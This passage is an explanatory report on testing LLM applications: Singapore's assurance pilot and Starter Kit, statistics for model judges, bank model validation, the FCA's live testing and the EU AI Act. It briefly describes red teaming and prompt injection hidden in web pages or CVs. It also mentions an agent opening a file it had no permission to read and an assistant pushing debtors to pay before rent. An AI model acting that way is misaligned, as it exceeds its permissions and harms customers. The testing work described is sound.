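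IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines that draws on the pilot, recommends adding test questions outside the application's subject. For example, a shop's chatbot should answer a question about refunds but decline one about criminal law.

Simulated users can make test questions more varied. For Changi Airport's chatbot, Guardrails AI worked with the airport's staff to describe different kinds of traveller, then used a language model to write many questions for each. The tests checked for invented facts, offensive content and refusals of reasonable requests. Simulated users may still write more clearly than real ones. In the British study of medical advice, tests with simulated patients did not predict the failures of real users.

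Testers can also alter existing questions, as Resaro did with its damaged records, and check that the answers change only when they should. Each altered question takes little work because the tester already knows the right answer to the original, but variants of one question do not widen the range of subjects tested.

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, looks for inputs that make an application misbehave. PRISM Eval's tool attacked the airport chatbot automatically, using each reply to improve the next attempt. Advai tested CheckMate, the scam-checking service, with 300 prompts from one public collection, 100 from another and 386 that people had written for the service. Some attacks came directly from the user and others were hidden in material that the application might read, such as a web page. Advai concluded that attacks written for the service were essential for finding weaknesses specific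 to it.

Testers can use a red team's success rate to help judge how much effort an attack takes and whether a repair has made it harder. The rate is not an estimate of how often an ordinary user will see a failure, because attackers choose the inputs most likely to cause one. Testers also need to count wrongly refused requests, just as FDA's proposed benchmarks would count excessive caution as a failure.

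### Human and model judges

Experts can recognise a poor summary even without written rules, but they are slow and expensive. Programs are cheap and consistent, but can only check things such as dates, amounts and fixed formats. A model judge can mark thousands of free-text answers. Testers used model judges for 13 of the 17 applications and people for 14, or the reverse, because the text and table in the foundation's report disagree.

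A judge needs precise instructions. "Faithful to the source", for example, can mean that the source supports every statement in a summary or only that it contradicts none of them. If a summary adds that the patient tolerated the procedure well and the source has no information about this, the summary meets only the second definition. A general quality score may also give every fact the same weight, although a wrong number of polyps can make an otherwise good summary useless.

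IMDA warns that model judges may mark the same answer differently on different runs or give higher marks to longer answers. PwC, another tester in the pilot, says a judge may be biased when it and the application use related models, though PwC had not seen this in its own work. Testers therefore need to compare a judge's marks with experts' marks on the same outputs.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

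Suppose a judge flags 8% of an application's outputs. Experts have found that it catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs. If p is the true failure rate, then

0.08 = 0.80 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p),

and so

p = (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04.

The true failure rate is about 4%, half the share the judge flagged. Among 1,000 outputs, 40 are failures, and the judge catches 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 good outputs, so most of its flags are wrong.

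This estimate depends heavily on the judge's error rates, especially how often it flags good outputs.

| Real failures caught | Good outputs wrongly flagged | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 4.0% |
| 70% | 5% | 4.6% |
| 90% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 3% | 6.5% |
| 80% | 7% | 1.4% |

Testers have to estimate the judge's error rates from a sample too. Suppose experts marked 240 outputs, and the judge caught 32 of the 40 failures and wrongly flagged ten of the 200 good outputs. If the judge then flags 80 of 1,000 new outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from zero to about 8.5%. Having the judge mark 10,000 outputs only lowers the upper limit to about 8%. If experts instead checked the judge on 2,000 good outputs, the interval would shrink to roughly 1.4% to 6.6%.

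A tester with limited expert time can have experts review all 80 flagged outputs and a random 300 of the 920 that the judge passed. If they confirm 32 of the flags and find three failures among the 300, the estimated number of failures in the 1,000 outputs is 32 + 920 × 3/300, or about 41, with a 95% interval of roughly 34 to 59. This method does not rely on error rates that experts measured on an earlier set of outputs, which may have been easier or harder to judge.

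### Different answers to the same question

Testers of three applications in the pilot struggled to get repeatable results. Developers can turn off a language model's random choices by setting a control called temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next fragment of text, but the answers can still vary.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at zero temperature and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

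The answers varied because of the way servers group requests from different users. The size of the group affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, and rounding makes the totals differ very slightly. When two text fragments are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model chooses, and all the later text builds on that choice. After the researchers made the calculations independent of group size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

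Small changes in a prompt can have large effects on a model's output. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation. The accuracy of Llama 2 13B on one task differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Language models learn from text in which layout and content are often correlated, so a formatting change that doesn't alter the meaning may still affect their predictions. Current models may be much less sensitive, but testers have to vary the prompts to find out.

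Running each prompt several times shows how consistent the application is. If an answer is wrong on one run in 20, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the problem, and even 20 runs have a 36% chance. But repetition adds little information about other questions. If N is the total number of outputs, m the number of runs per prompt and ρ the correlation between the results of runs on the same prompt, the outputs are worth about

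N ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. With 100 prompts, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 outputs are worth about 182. One run each of 1,000 different prompts would give a far better estimate of the overall failure rate. When money is short, IMDA suggests running the whole set once and repeating a smaller part, such as the prompts that gave borderline answers. This is a sensible way to look for unstable answers, but borderline prompts will probably make the application look less consistent than it is overall.

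### Testing after an update

A new version of the model can change an application's behaviour in ways that an average score hides. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved at the same task over the same period.

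The share of GPT-4's programming answers that would run without editing also fell, from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun adding formatting marks around its code, which a person could easily delete. An application that passed the answers straight to another program would have stopped working, even if the code was just as good.

Regression testing checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. The tester runs the old and new versions on the same questions with the same settings and compares the results question by question. If the old version passes 460 of 500 questions and the new one passes 465, the new version may have fixed 25 answers and broken 20. Running the old version twice shows how many results change by chance. Experts can then review the broken answers. A single broken answer about a drug dose could be reason enough to stop the release.

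If the new version had fixed 15 answers and broken 40, the difference would probably not be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, a gap that large would occur less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

A model judge can help with the comparison because some of its errors cancel out. If the judge in the earlier example flags 8% of the old version's outputs and 11% of the new version's, the failure rate has risen by 3 ÷ 0.75, or four percentage points. This assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both versions. They could change if the new version writes longer answers or if the judge is updated.

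IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after significant changes to the model, the instructions or the connected systems, and using a smaller set for routine checks. It also suggests adding questions when users report problems that the tests missed. Testers should keep some questions hidden from the developers, as NIST does in its face-recognition tests. Repeating the tests is harder when a supplier changes the model without notice, which is also a problem for makers of medical devices.

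### The Starter Kit

IMDA published version 1.0 of the Starter Kit in January 2026, after more than 60 companies had commented on a draft. The draft covered four risks, and the final version covers five.

| Risk | Tests of the whole application | Parts to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or inaccurate content | Questions within and outside its subject | Document search |
| Bias in decisions | Comparing results between groups, or changing only a personal characteristic | Model, instructions and input filter |
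| Undesirable content | How often harmful content appears, how easily users can elicit it, and how often the application refuses reasonable requests | Instructions and filters |
| Leaks of sensitive data | Which data it reveals and how easily | Instructions and filters |
| Adversarial prompts | Direct attacks and attacks hidden in documents or web pages | Instructions and filters |

The kit advises organisations to choose their pass marks before testing, to avoid adjusting them to fit the results. Organisations can base a mark on human performance, an earlier version or a similar product. For illegal content and subjects such as self-harm, the kit calls for no failures on the chosen test. It allows organisations to relax other pass marks after testing if they document their reasons. A company under pressure to launch could misuse this allowance, and because the scheme is voluntary, no outside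 body has to approve the change.

The reliability of a pass also depends on the number of prompts tested. The kit suggests at least 30 to 50 for a narrow subject and 100 to 200 for a broader one. If the pass mark is 95% and an application answers 96 of 100 prompts acceptably, its true rate could be as low as 90%. Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 independent prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that the kit gives, repeating a claim from the pilot report. With 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be only 63%.

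Organisations can run some of the tests with Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's free software, which converts scores into grades from A to E. In an example from the foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, GPT-4o judges whether an application has revealed sensitive data. Users who rely on the grade still need to find out how often the judging model is wrong.

### The sandbox and accredited testers

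The pilot led to a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which launched on 7 July 2025, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. Organisations and testers choose each other through commercial discussions and have three months to finish the tests and write a case study for publication, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*.

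By May 2026, the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). The latest group included a hiring assistant, a legal research tool and a chatbot that supports children's emotional health. Changi General Hospital returned with a chatbot that helps junior doctors find guidance on diagnosis and drug doses.

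Participants in the pilot had asked for a way to recognise competent testers. Singapore announced an accreditation scheme in May 2026, and AI Verify Foundation has since launched it with a first group of accredited firms. The foundation checks each firm's finances, track record and capacity, and assesses its technical ability against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* says that firms pay no fee and must renew after 12 months. Accreditation covers a firm's competence in a stated range of tests, not the applications it tests. The firm's assessment of an application does not cover later changes to that application.

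The foundation, which is separate from Singapore's national accreditation body, has closer ties to the firms it assesses than most accreditation bodies do. It introduces accredited firms to possible customers and has testing firms among its members. Resaro, one of its premier members, had expressed interest in accreditation. An outside review of the foundation's decisions would give buyers more reason to trust them, although these ties do not mean that its assessments are unfair.

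On 14 October 2026, IMDA presented the accreditation scheme alongside a testing guide for AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions (AsiaOne, *No single safeguard is sufficient*, 2026). The guide covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). Checking intermediate steps is even more important for agents, because an agent can reach the right result after opening a file it had no permission to read.

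Two accredited firms could still report different failure rates for the same application, because they may choose different questions, judges and definitions of failure. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to make such results easier to reproduce and compare. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the standard would cover benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI.

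## Banks, model validation and the UK regulator's live testing

Singapore's pilot required an outside tester, but banks mostly rely on their own staff to check models. A large bank uses hundreds of models, which turn data into estimates, to decide who gets a loan or which payments look like fraud. Staff who did not build a model validate it, which means they check it before the bank uses it and keep checking it afterwards. The bank pays for validation, and government examiners can inspect the work.

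Validation is first-party checking if the bank built the model, no matter how separate the validation and development teams are. If the bank bought the model, it is the second party because it is the supplier's customer.

### How a bank checks a model

When validators review a model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default within a year, they start with its design and data. They ask why the model uses each piece of information and whether the borrowers in the training data resemble the bank's current customers, because a model built on the records of salaried employees may work badly for the self-employed.

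Validators also compare the model's estimates with what happened. If the model gave each of 2,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 100 should have defaulted. The number would usually fall between about 80 and 120 if the estimates were right, so 140 defaults suggest that the model underestimates the risk. This range assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession many lose their jobs at once, so validators have to judge whether the model or the economy explains the excess.

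The checks continue while the model is in use. Since a default can take a year to appear, the bank also watches for earlier signs of trouble, such as a change in the kind of people applying.

Validation helps only if the lending department cannot ignore the results. Regulators use the term "effective challenge" for criticism by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Validators may be able to refuse approval, restrict a model to small loans, or make the bank add a safety margin to its estimates.

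### The American guidance of 2011 and 2026

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, put these ideas into joint guidance in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks' models underestimated how many investments could fail together.

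On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with shorter guidance, known as SR 26-2 or OCC Bulletin 2026-13. The law firm Orrick compares the two versions in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | Those with assets of $1 billion or more | Those with assets of more than $30 billion |
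| Definition of a model | Includes methods based on mathematical theories | Covers only complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Validators' independence | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | The rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Comparing estimates with outcomes | Detailed advice on particular tests | A brief account that lets methods vary between models |
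| Models bought from suppliers | Covered | The principles apply even if the bank cannot validate the model or get information about it |

The agencies kept the three parts of validation and the idea of effective challenge. They also let banks give a model less attention if it is simple and little depends on it. Smaller banks may still find the guidance relevant if they use many complex models.

The largest change may be in how much force the guidance has. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners can still act against a bank that breaks the law or uses models unsafely. The 2011 text was also only guidance, but Orrick reports complaints that banks had to treat it as more prescriptive than intended. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress,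 had concluded that the 2011 text was legally a rule.

One risk of loosening the advice on independence is that a validator whose bonus depends on launching products can write a thorough report and still hesitate to recommend blocking a launch. But separate reporting lines do not give validators the skills to test a neural network, and small banks may not have enough staff for a separate team.

The new guidance excludes agentic AI and generative AI, which includes language models. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers a neural network that scores card payments for fraud, but not a language model that writes to the customer about a blocked payment.

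### What banks have instead

The agencies said in April that they would "in the near future" ask for public comments on model risk and banks' use of AI, but they do not appear to have done so by early December. In the meantime, Orrick advises banks to govern the excluded systems through their general risk management.

Commentators warn banks not to treat the exclusion as permission to do nothing. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* attributes the exclusion to how fast the technology is changing. The magazine's other article points out that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges these systems. It says most institutions have an AI committee, a list of approved tools and a policy against using others. These measures control which systems staff use, but they do not show that an approved system gives customers correct answers.

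By June, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine inspections, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

On 4 November, OCC (2026) published the most detailed federal document, a framework for its examiners. It covers "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now use for all AI, but OCC says it applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a system could do rather than to its sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal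 documents.

The framework also adapts validation to language models. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the scope, frequency and independence of checks may depend on how much a system's outputs vary and whether its supplier keeps updating it. Monitoring may need to cover rare, harmful events as well as average performance.

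The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against its framework for bank examiners, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably do so anyway, because they can learn from it what an examiner may ask.

### Validating an assistant for customers in debt

Suppose a bank wants an assistant to chat with customers who have fallen behind on a loan. The assistant asks about their income, spending and other debts, explains their options and proposes a monthly payment. A supplier's foundation model writes the replies using documents the bank has approved.

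**Concept and data.** Validators can check the assistant's instructions, the approved documents and which accounts it can open, but they cannot inspect the supplier's training data. The model may have learned debt rules that have since changed or apply in another country, and it may have seen the public test questions the bank plans to use.

MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that Britain's financial regulator held discussions with about 140 firms in 2025 and found that firms struggle to judge whether suppliers' use of AI fits the firms' own risk policies.

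The bank can write new questions on which an outdated or foreign rule would give the wrong answer. It can also move arithmetic out of the model. Suppose a customer earns £400 a week and spends £1,650 a month on essentials. The monthly income is 400 × 52 ÷ 12, or about £1,733, which leaves about £83 for debts. A model that counts four weeks to a month gets £1,600, and its reply to the customer shows nothing left for debts. If the model only extracts "£400" and "weekly", ordinary code can do the calculation, much as UpDoc's fixed rules calculate insulin doses, and validators can test that code fully.

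Comparing outputs with outcomes is harder for the assistant than for a model that predicts loan defaults. A predicted default can be checked against whether the borrower defaulted, but nobody sees what would have happened if the assistant had given a customer different advice. A customer may follow a sensible plan and then lose a job, or ignore a bad plan and recover.

The amount customers repay is the most convenient substitute, but using it could reward harmful behaviour. An assistant that persuaded people to pay the bank before their rent would score well even if some of them were later evicted, and the bank might never learn of the evictions.

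A better substitute is a trial that assigns customers at random to the assistant or to trained staff and compares how many payment plans fail within six months. If 30% of plans fail with staff and 25% with the assistant, the bank needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250

customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial should also record missed rent and complaints. Its result applies to the version tested, which the supplier may have replaced by the time the six months are over.

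Validators can compare two default estimates by subtracting one from the other, but they can't compare free-text replies this way. Two quite different replies to a customer in debt may both be good, and a small difference in wording may be important. For example, changing "we may be able to pause your payments" to "we will pause your payments" turns information into a promise.

The bank can have debt specialists mark conversations against written requirements, such as never promising a concession and always mentioning free debt advice. It can extend their marking with the automatic methods that Singapore's testers used. But specialists also disagree, and if two of them give different verdicts on 30 of 200 conversations, a difference of two percentage points between versions of the assistant may reflect who did the marking.

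Reviews of this kind also provide little evidence about rare mistakes. If an assistant handled 20,000 conversations a month and reviewers found no dangerous advice in 600 chosen at random, up to 100 conversations a month could still contain dangerous advice, by the 3/n rule.

**Continuing monitoring** carries over best, because the bank keeps every conversation. Suppose the assistant normally passes 12% of customers to a person, often because they seem distressed. If the figure falls to 5% in a week with 1,000 conversations, the drop is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Either the customers have changed or the assistant has become worse at noticing distress, and staff would have to read some conversations to find out which. Repeating a fixed set of test conversations would help, because a change in those results could not be due to the customers.

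**Authority to challenge or block.** Validators can refuse to approve the assistant, as they can with a default model, or let it draft replies for an employee to approve. If each conversation has ten replies and checking one takes a minute, 20,000 conversations a month require about 3,300 hours of checking, or more than 20 full-time staff. Checking only the proposed payment plan would take about two full-time staff. That would catch an unaffordable plan but not a false statement earlier in the conversation.

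The validators can make the bank switch the assistant off, but they cannot make the supplier correct the model or keep an old version available. The bank therefore needs enough trained staff to take over the conversations, or it will find it hard to switch the assistant off.

### Live testing in Britain

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat customers, offers some firms outside help with these problems. Its AI Live Testing programme started work with a first group in October 2025. Every participant works with the programme's technical partner, Advai, the London company that tested the scam-checking service in Singapore's pilot. Firms in Singapore's programme, by contrast, choose their own testers.

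In *AI Live Testing*, Towers (2026), who heads a data science department at the FCA, says the regulator's live testing programme is for firms that have a mature proof of concept, are ready to test it under controlled conditions in the market and intend to launch soon. Firms at an earlier stage can use a separate programme, the Supercharged Sandbox.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Testing began | October 2025 | April 2026 |
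| Participants | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (Scottish Widows), Palindrome, UBS |
| Uses | Debt resolution, financial advice, complaints, help with spending and saving | Investment support, credit-score insights, payments by AI agents, money-laundering detection, identity checks |

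The first group's uses come from FCA (2025) and the second group's from FCA (2026). Debt resolution resembles the example above, but the FCA has not described how any of these systems works.

The programme has three phases. In the first, discovery, the firm works with specialists in regulation and testing. The second examines the firm's framework for evaluating its system, and the third tests the system itself. Towers stresses that the FCA looks at the whole system rather than the foundation model. For a debt assistant, this would include the limits on what customers can type and what the model can send back, the employees who step in, and how the bank measures success.

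The FCA promises technical and regulatory support for participants and a public evaluation report for the industry. It has not announced a certificate, a pass mark or an exemption from its rules. A bank that completes the programme is still responsible if its assistant misleads a customer.

### What firms asked and how the FCA has answered

The FCA proposed the programme in April 2025 and received 67 responses, only 15 of them from firms it regulates. Most of the others came from consultancies, technology companies, universities and similar bodies, some of which sell AI or AI testing. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports broad support but also several doubts about whether firms can test AI adequately.

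Almost all respondents pointed out that AI systems can give different answers to the same question, which makes it hard to know how much testing is enough. Some asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or 95% was needed, and whether a system had to beat human staff or only match them. About 500 independent test cases would usually be enough to tell 90% from 95%. The acceptable figure depends on the kind of error. A debt assistant may be tolerable if it is too formal in 5% of conversations, but not if it tells 5% of customers to stop paying rent.

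The FCA has not set a general figure. Towers argues that the risks and benefits of AI can be understood only in a specific use, so the programme uses each firm's own measures. That is reasonable for a test of 15 quite different projects but gives little help to firms outside the programme.

Respondents also complained that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose how their models work, what biases they have or how often they are wrong. Some firms therefore use only models they have built themselves. The FCA's main answer is to explore "output-driven validation" (*FS25/5*, 2025), which means judging a system by its results. This doesn't require the supplier's training data, but it works less well where good results are hard to define or take months to appear, as they do for debt advice.

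A few respondents worried about personal liability. British rules make named senior managers answerable for their part of a firm and expect them to take "reasonable steps" to prevent failures. If nobody knows what steps are reasonable for a language model, a manager may be safest refusing it, even if it would make fewer mistakes than staff. The FCA has said it will rely on its existing rules rather than write new ones for AI, so this uncertainty can shrink only as the FCA explains how those rules apply.

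Respondents wanted the programme kept separate from the FCA's supervision of firms. Towers says that participants' difficulties give the regulator "material intelligence", including about key risks. This intelligence is one of the programme's main benefits to the public, but a firm that expects it to lead to an investigation may bring only its safest project.

### The good-practice paper

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision of firms, AI Live Testing and other work. A parliamentary committee had called for practical guidance by the end of the year. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the FCA paper concentrates on the treatment of customers (especially vulnerable ones), accountability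 within firms, and keeping services running when something fails. It also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026).

Rundle (2026) argues in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that the paper does little to clarify what the FCA expects. According to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, other lawyers think the FCA is preparing to act on failings it has found at more than 200 companies. If both views are right, firms could face enforcement over standards they find unclear.

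On 24 November, the FCA added a statement of its expectations for AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The statement is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

The second group is due to finish testing by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish its evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, there is no public evidence on how well the tested systems performed or whether testing led any firm to change or abandon one.

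### Checkers inside and outside the bank

A bank's own validators can read customers' conversations, follow up complaints and check a year later whether anyone dealt with their criticisms, which outsiders can rarely do. The validators can also stop a launch. But they work for the organisation that wants to launch the product, and the American agencies now give less advice on protecting them from pressure to approve it.

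Advai does not depend on any one bank for its place in the programme, but the FCA describes its role as helping firms develop and deploy their systems as well as assess them. An adviser may be slow to conclude that a safeguard it suggested does not work. Advai also sells testing commercially, so today's participants could become its customers. This conflict of interest is common among paid assessors.

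An outside body with access to several banks can find faults that each bank would probably miss alone. Suppose eight banks use the same foundation model, which gives dangerous debt advice in one conversation in 5,000. If each bank reviews 500 conversations, it has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. Together they have a 55% chance, but only if someone collects the results. A regulator is well placed to do this because competing banks have little reason to tell one another about their mistakes.

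## The EU AI Act, its standards and its notified bodies

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and covers AI in almost every industry. It bans a few uses and sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Software that scores loan applicants counts as high-risk, so a bank in the EU that uses it will have to meet the Act's requirements as well as satisfy its own validators.

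The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on why a system counts as high-risk.

### Which systems are high-risk

Certain EU safety laws require a third party to assess some products before sale. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one. Most eye-screening software sold as a medical device would probably qualify. In the Omnibus, the European Union narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude systems that only add convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

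A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in one of the Act's annexes, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and courts and elections. A listed system is exempt from this classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only removes duplicate job applications. The maker decides whether the exemption applies, but must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption.

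Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) that the rule for products ignores the risk that AI itself adds to them. For example, EU law does not require outside assessment of most custom-made medical devices, so custom-made AI software that informs life-or-death treatment decisions could fall outside the high-risk class.

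### What the maker has to show

Most duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a system (or has one developed) and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The table applies these duties to two hypothetical systems.

| Duty | Language model that screens job applicants | Face matching at a border |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Consider that it may reject qualified people who write unconventionally | Consider that officers may stop the wrong traveller |
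| Data governance | Test it on applications from people of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups | Test it on faces like those of the travellers, in the border's own lighting |
| Technical documentation | Describe the supplier's model, the instructions and the test results | Describe the algorithm's version, the threshold and the test results |
| Logging | Record each ranking | Record each search and match |
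| Human oversight | Let recruiters overrule a ranking | Let officers check a match before acting |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Check that hidden text in a CV cannot raise its rank | Check that blurred images or masks do not fool it |
| Quality management | Follow written procedures for design, testing and updates | The same |
| Monitoring after sale | Compare results between groups of applicants | Count false matches |

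Testing for bias can require information that data protection law normally prohibits using. The Omnibus lets the maker of the hiring tool use data on applicants' ethnicity if synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate. The maker must restrict access to the data and delete it after correcting the bias.

### Who checks before sale

The table combines the routes in the European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the rule, with the changes made by the Omnibus.

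| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics | The maker |
| Biometrics, if the maker has fully applied harmonised standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker chooses |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the maker has applied only some of them | A notified body |
| The same, for police, immigration or asylum authorities | A public market surveillance authority |
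| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and similar products | Whoever the law for that product requires |

In a self-assessment, the maker checks its own quality system, documentation and development process. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark to show buyers that the system meets EU requirements.

A notified body audits the quality system and examines the technical documentation, including the data where necessary. It can ask for more evidence, and must run its own tests if the maker's are unsatisfactory. Makers hire and pay notified bodies, and Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this relationship.

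### The hiring tool

Suppose a company uses a supplier's foundation model to build a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Employment is one of the uses listed in the Act, and ranking applicants involves profiling them, so the tool is high-risk. The company runs the tests, writes the documentation, signs the declaration and registers the tool. The CE mark on the tool is therefore based on a first-party declaration, and nobody outside the company has to examine the evidence before employers start using the tool.

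After the tool is sold, a national market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and investigate, but it needs a reason to do so. Rejected applicants may be unable to provide one because each sees only their own decision. If the tool shortlisted 20% of qualified men and 15% of qualified women, no woman could detect the difference from her own rejection. An employer with enough applicants could find it by comparing the two groups.

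If the same company develops both the foundation model and the hiring tool, the Commission's AI Office rather than a national authority supervises the tool. The Commission can later extend notified-body assessment to hiring and other listed uses, but must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

### The border camera

How border officers use a camera can determine who checks the software. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses excludes one-to-one verification, such as a passport gate comparing a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport.

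A camera that compares everyone in the queue with a watchlist performs remote biometric identification, which the Act classes under biometrics. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines remote biometric identification as identifying people "without their active involvement", typically at a distance.

In a third case, the traveller looks into a camera at a desk and the software searches the watchlist. This is probably not remote identification, because the traveller takes part. The system would still be high-risk as a border-control use, but its maker could assess it without a notified body.

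While harmonised standards are missing, an outside body must assess the queue camera. Because a border authority will use the system, that body is the market surveillance authority, which may be the national data protection regulator. Such a regulator knows how to examine documents, but measuring a face-matching system's error rates requires a laboratory, as the British police tests showed.

A maker that fully applies harmonised standards covering all the requirements can choose self-assessment even for the queue camera. Publishing the standards could therefore reduce outside checking of some of the most sensitive systems on the list.

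### AI inside regulated products

Makers of regulated products follow their sectors' existing procedures, and Jacobs and colleagues found that these vary widely. In type examination, which BSI carried out on the Hedkayse helmet, the notified body examines the design but does not have to audit the maker's quality system. This procedure suits a helmet better than software that changes every month. The Omnibus addresses part of this criticism by requiring a quality-system assessment for high-risk AI in regulated products.

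Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without a notified body, if it has applied harmonised standards. A manufacturer that adds AI to the product keeps this option only if it also applies standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI.

Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars, aircraft or, since the Omnibus, machinery. Lawmakers and regulators are to add matching requirements to the rules for those sectors, as EASA has begun to do for aviation.

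### What harmonised standards do

The Act's requirements, such as an "appropriate level" of accuracy, are too general to test against. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Providers can use another method, but they must show that it is good enough.

In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the two organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a revised one of August 2025.

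CEN-CENELEC has finished one standard for the Act, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), which covers quality management. Its *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that the draft turned the Act's article on quality management into controls that a company can implement and audit. Many firms already follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management, but following it does not give them the Act's presumption of compliance.

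EN 18286 may not provide it yet either. European Parliament Research calls EN 18286 a harmonised standard, but Lumenova AI (2025), a software vendor, says the Official Journal has not cited the standard. Lumenova has since updated the page that says this. According to Lumenova, the standard, once cited, would cover the duty to have a quality management system and part of the duty to write technical documentation. Even then, a maker of border cameras would lack standards for most of the other requirements.

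The rest of the standards, including those on risk management, data and robustness, were still in development in October 2026. Part of the delay comes from the procedure, in which a committee agrees on a draft, national bodies comment on it and a vote follows. Smith says in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the quality management draft overtook another draft that had reached consensus but had not yet gone to a vote.

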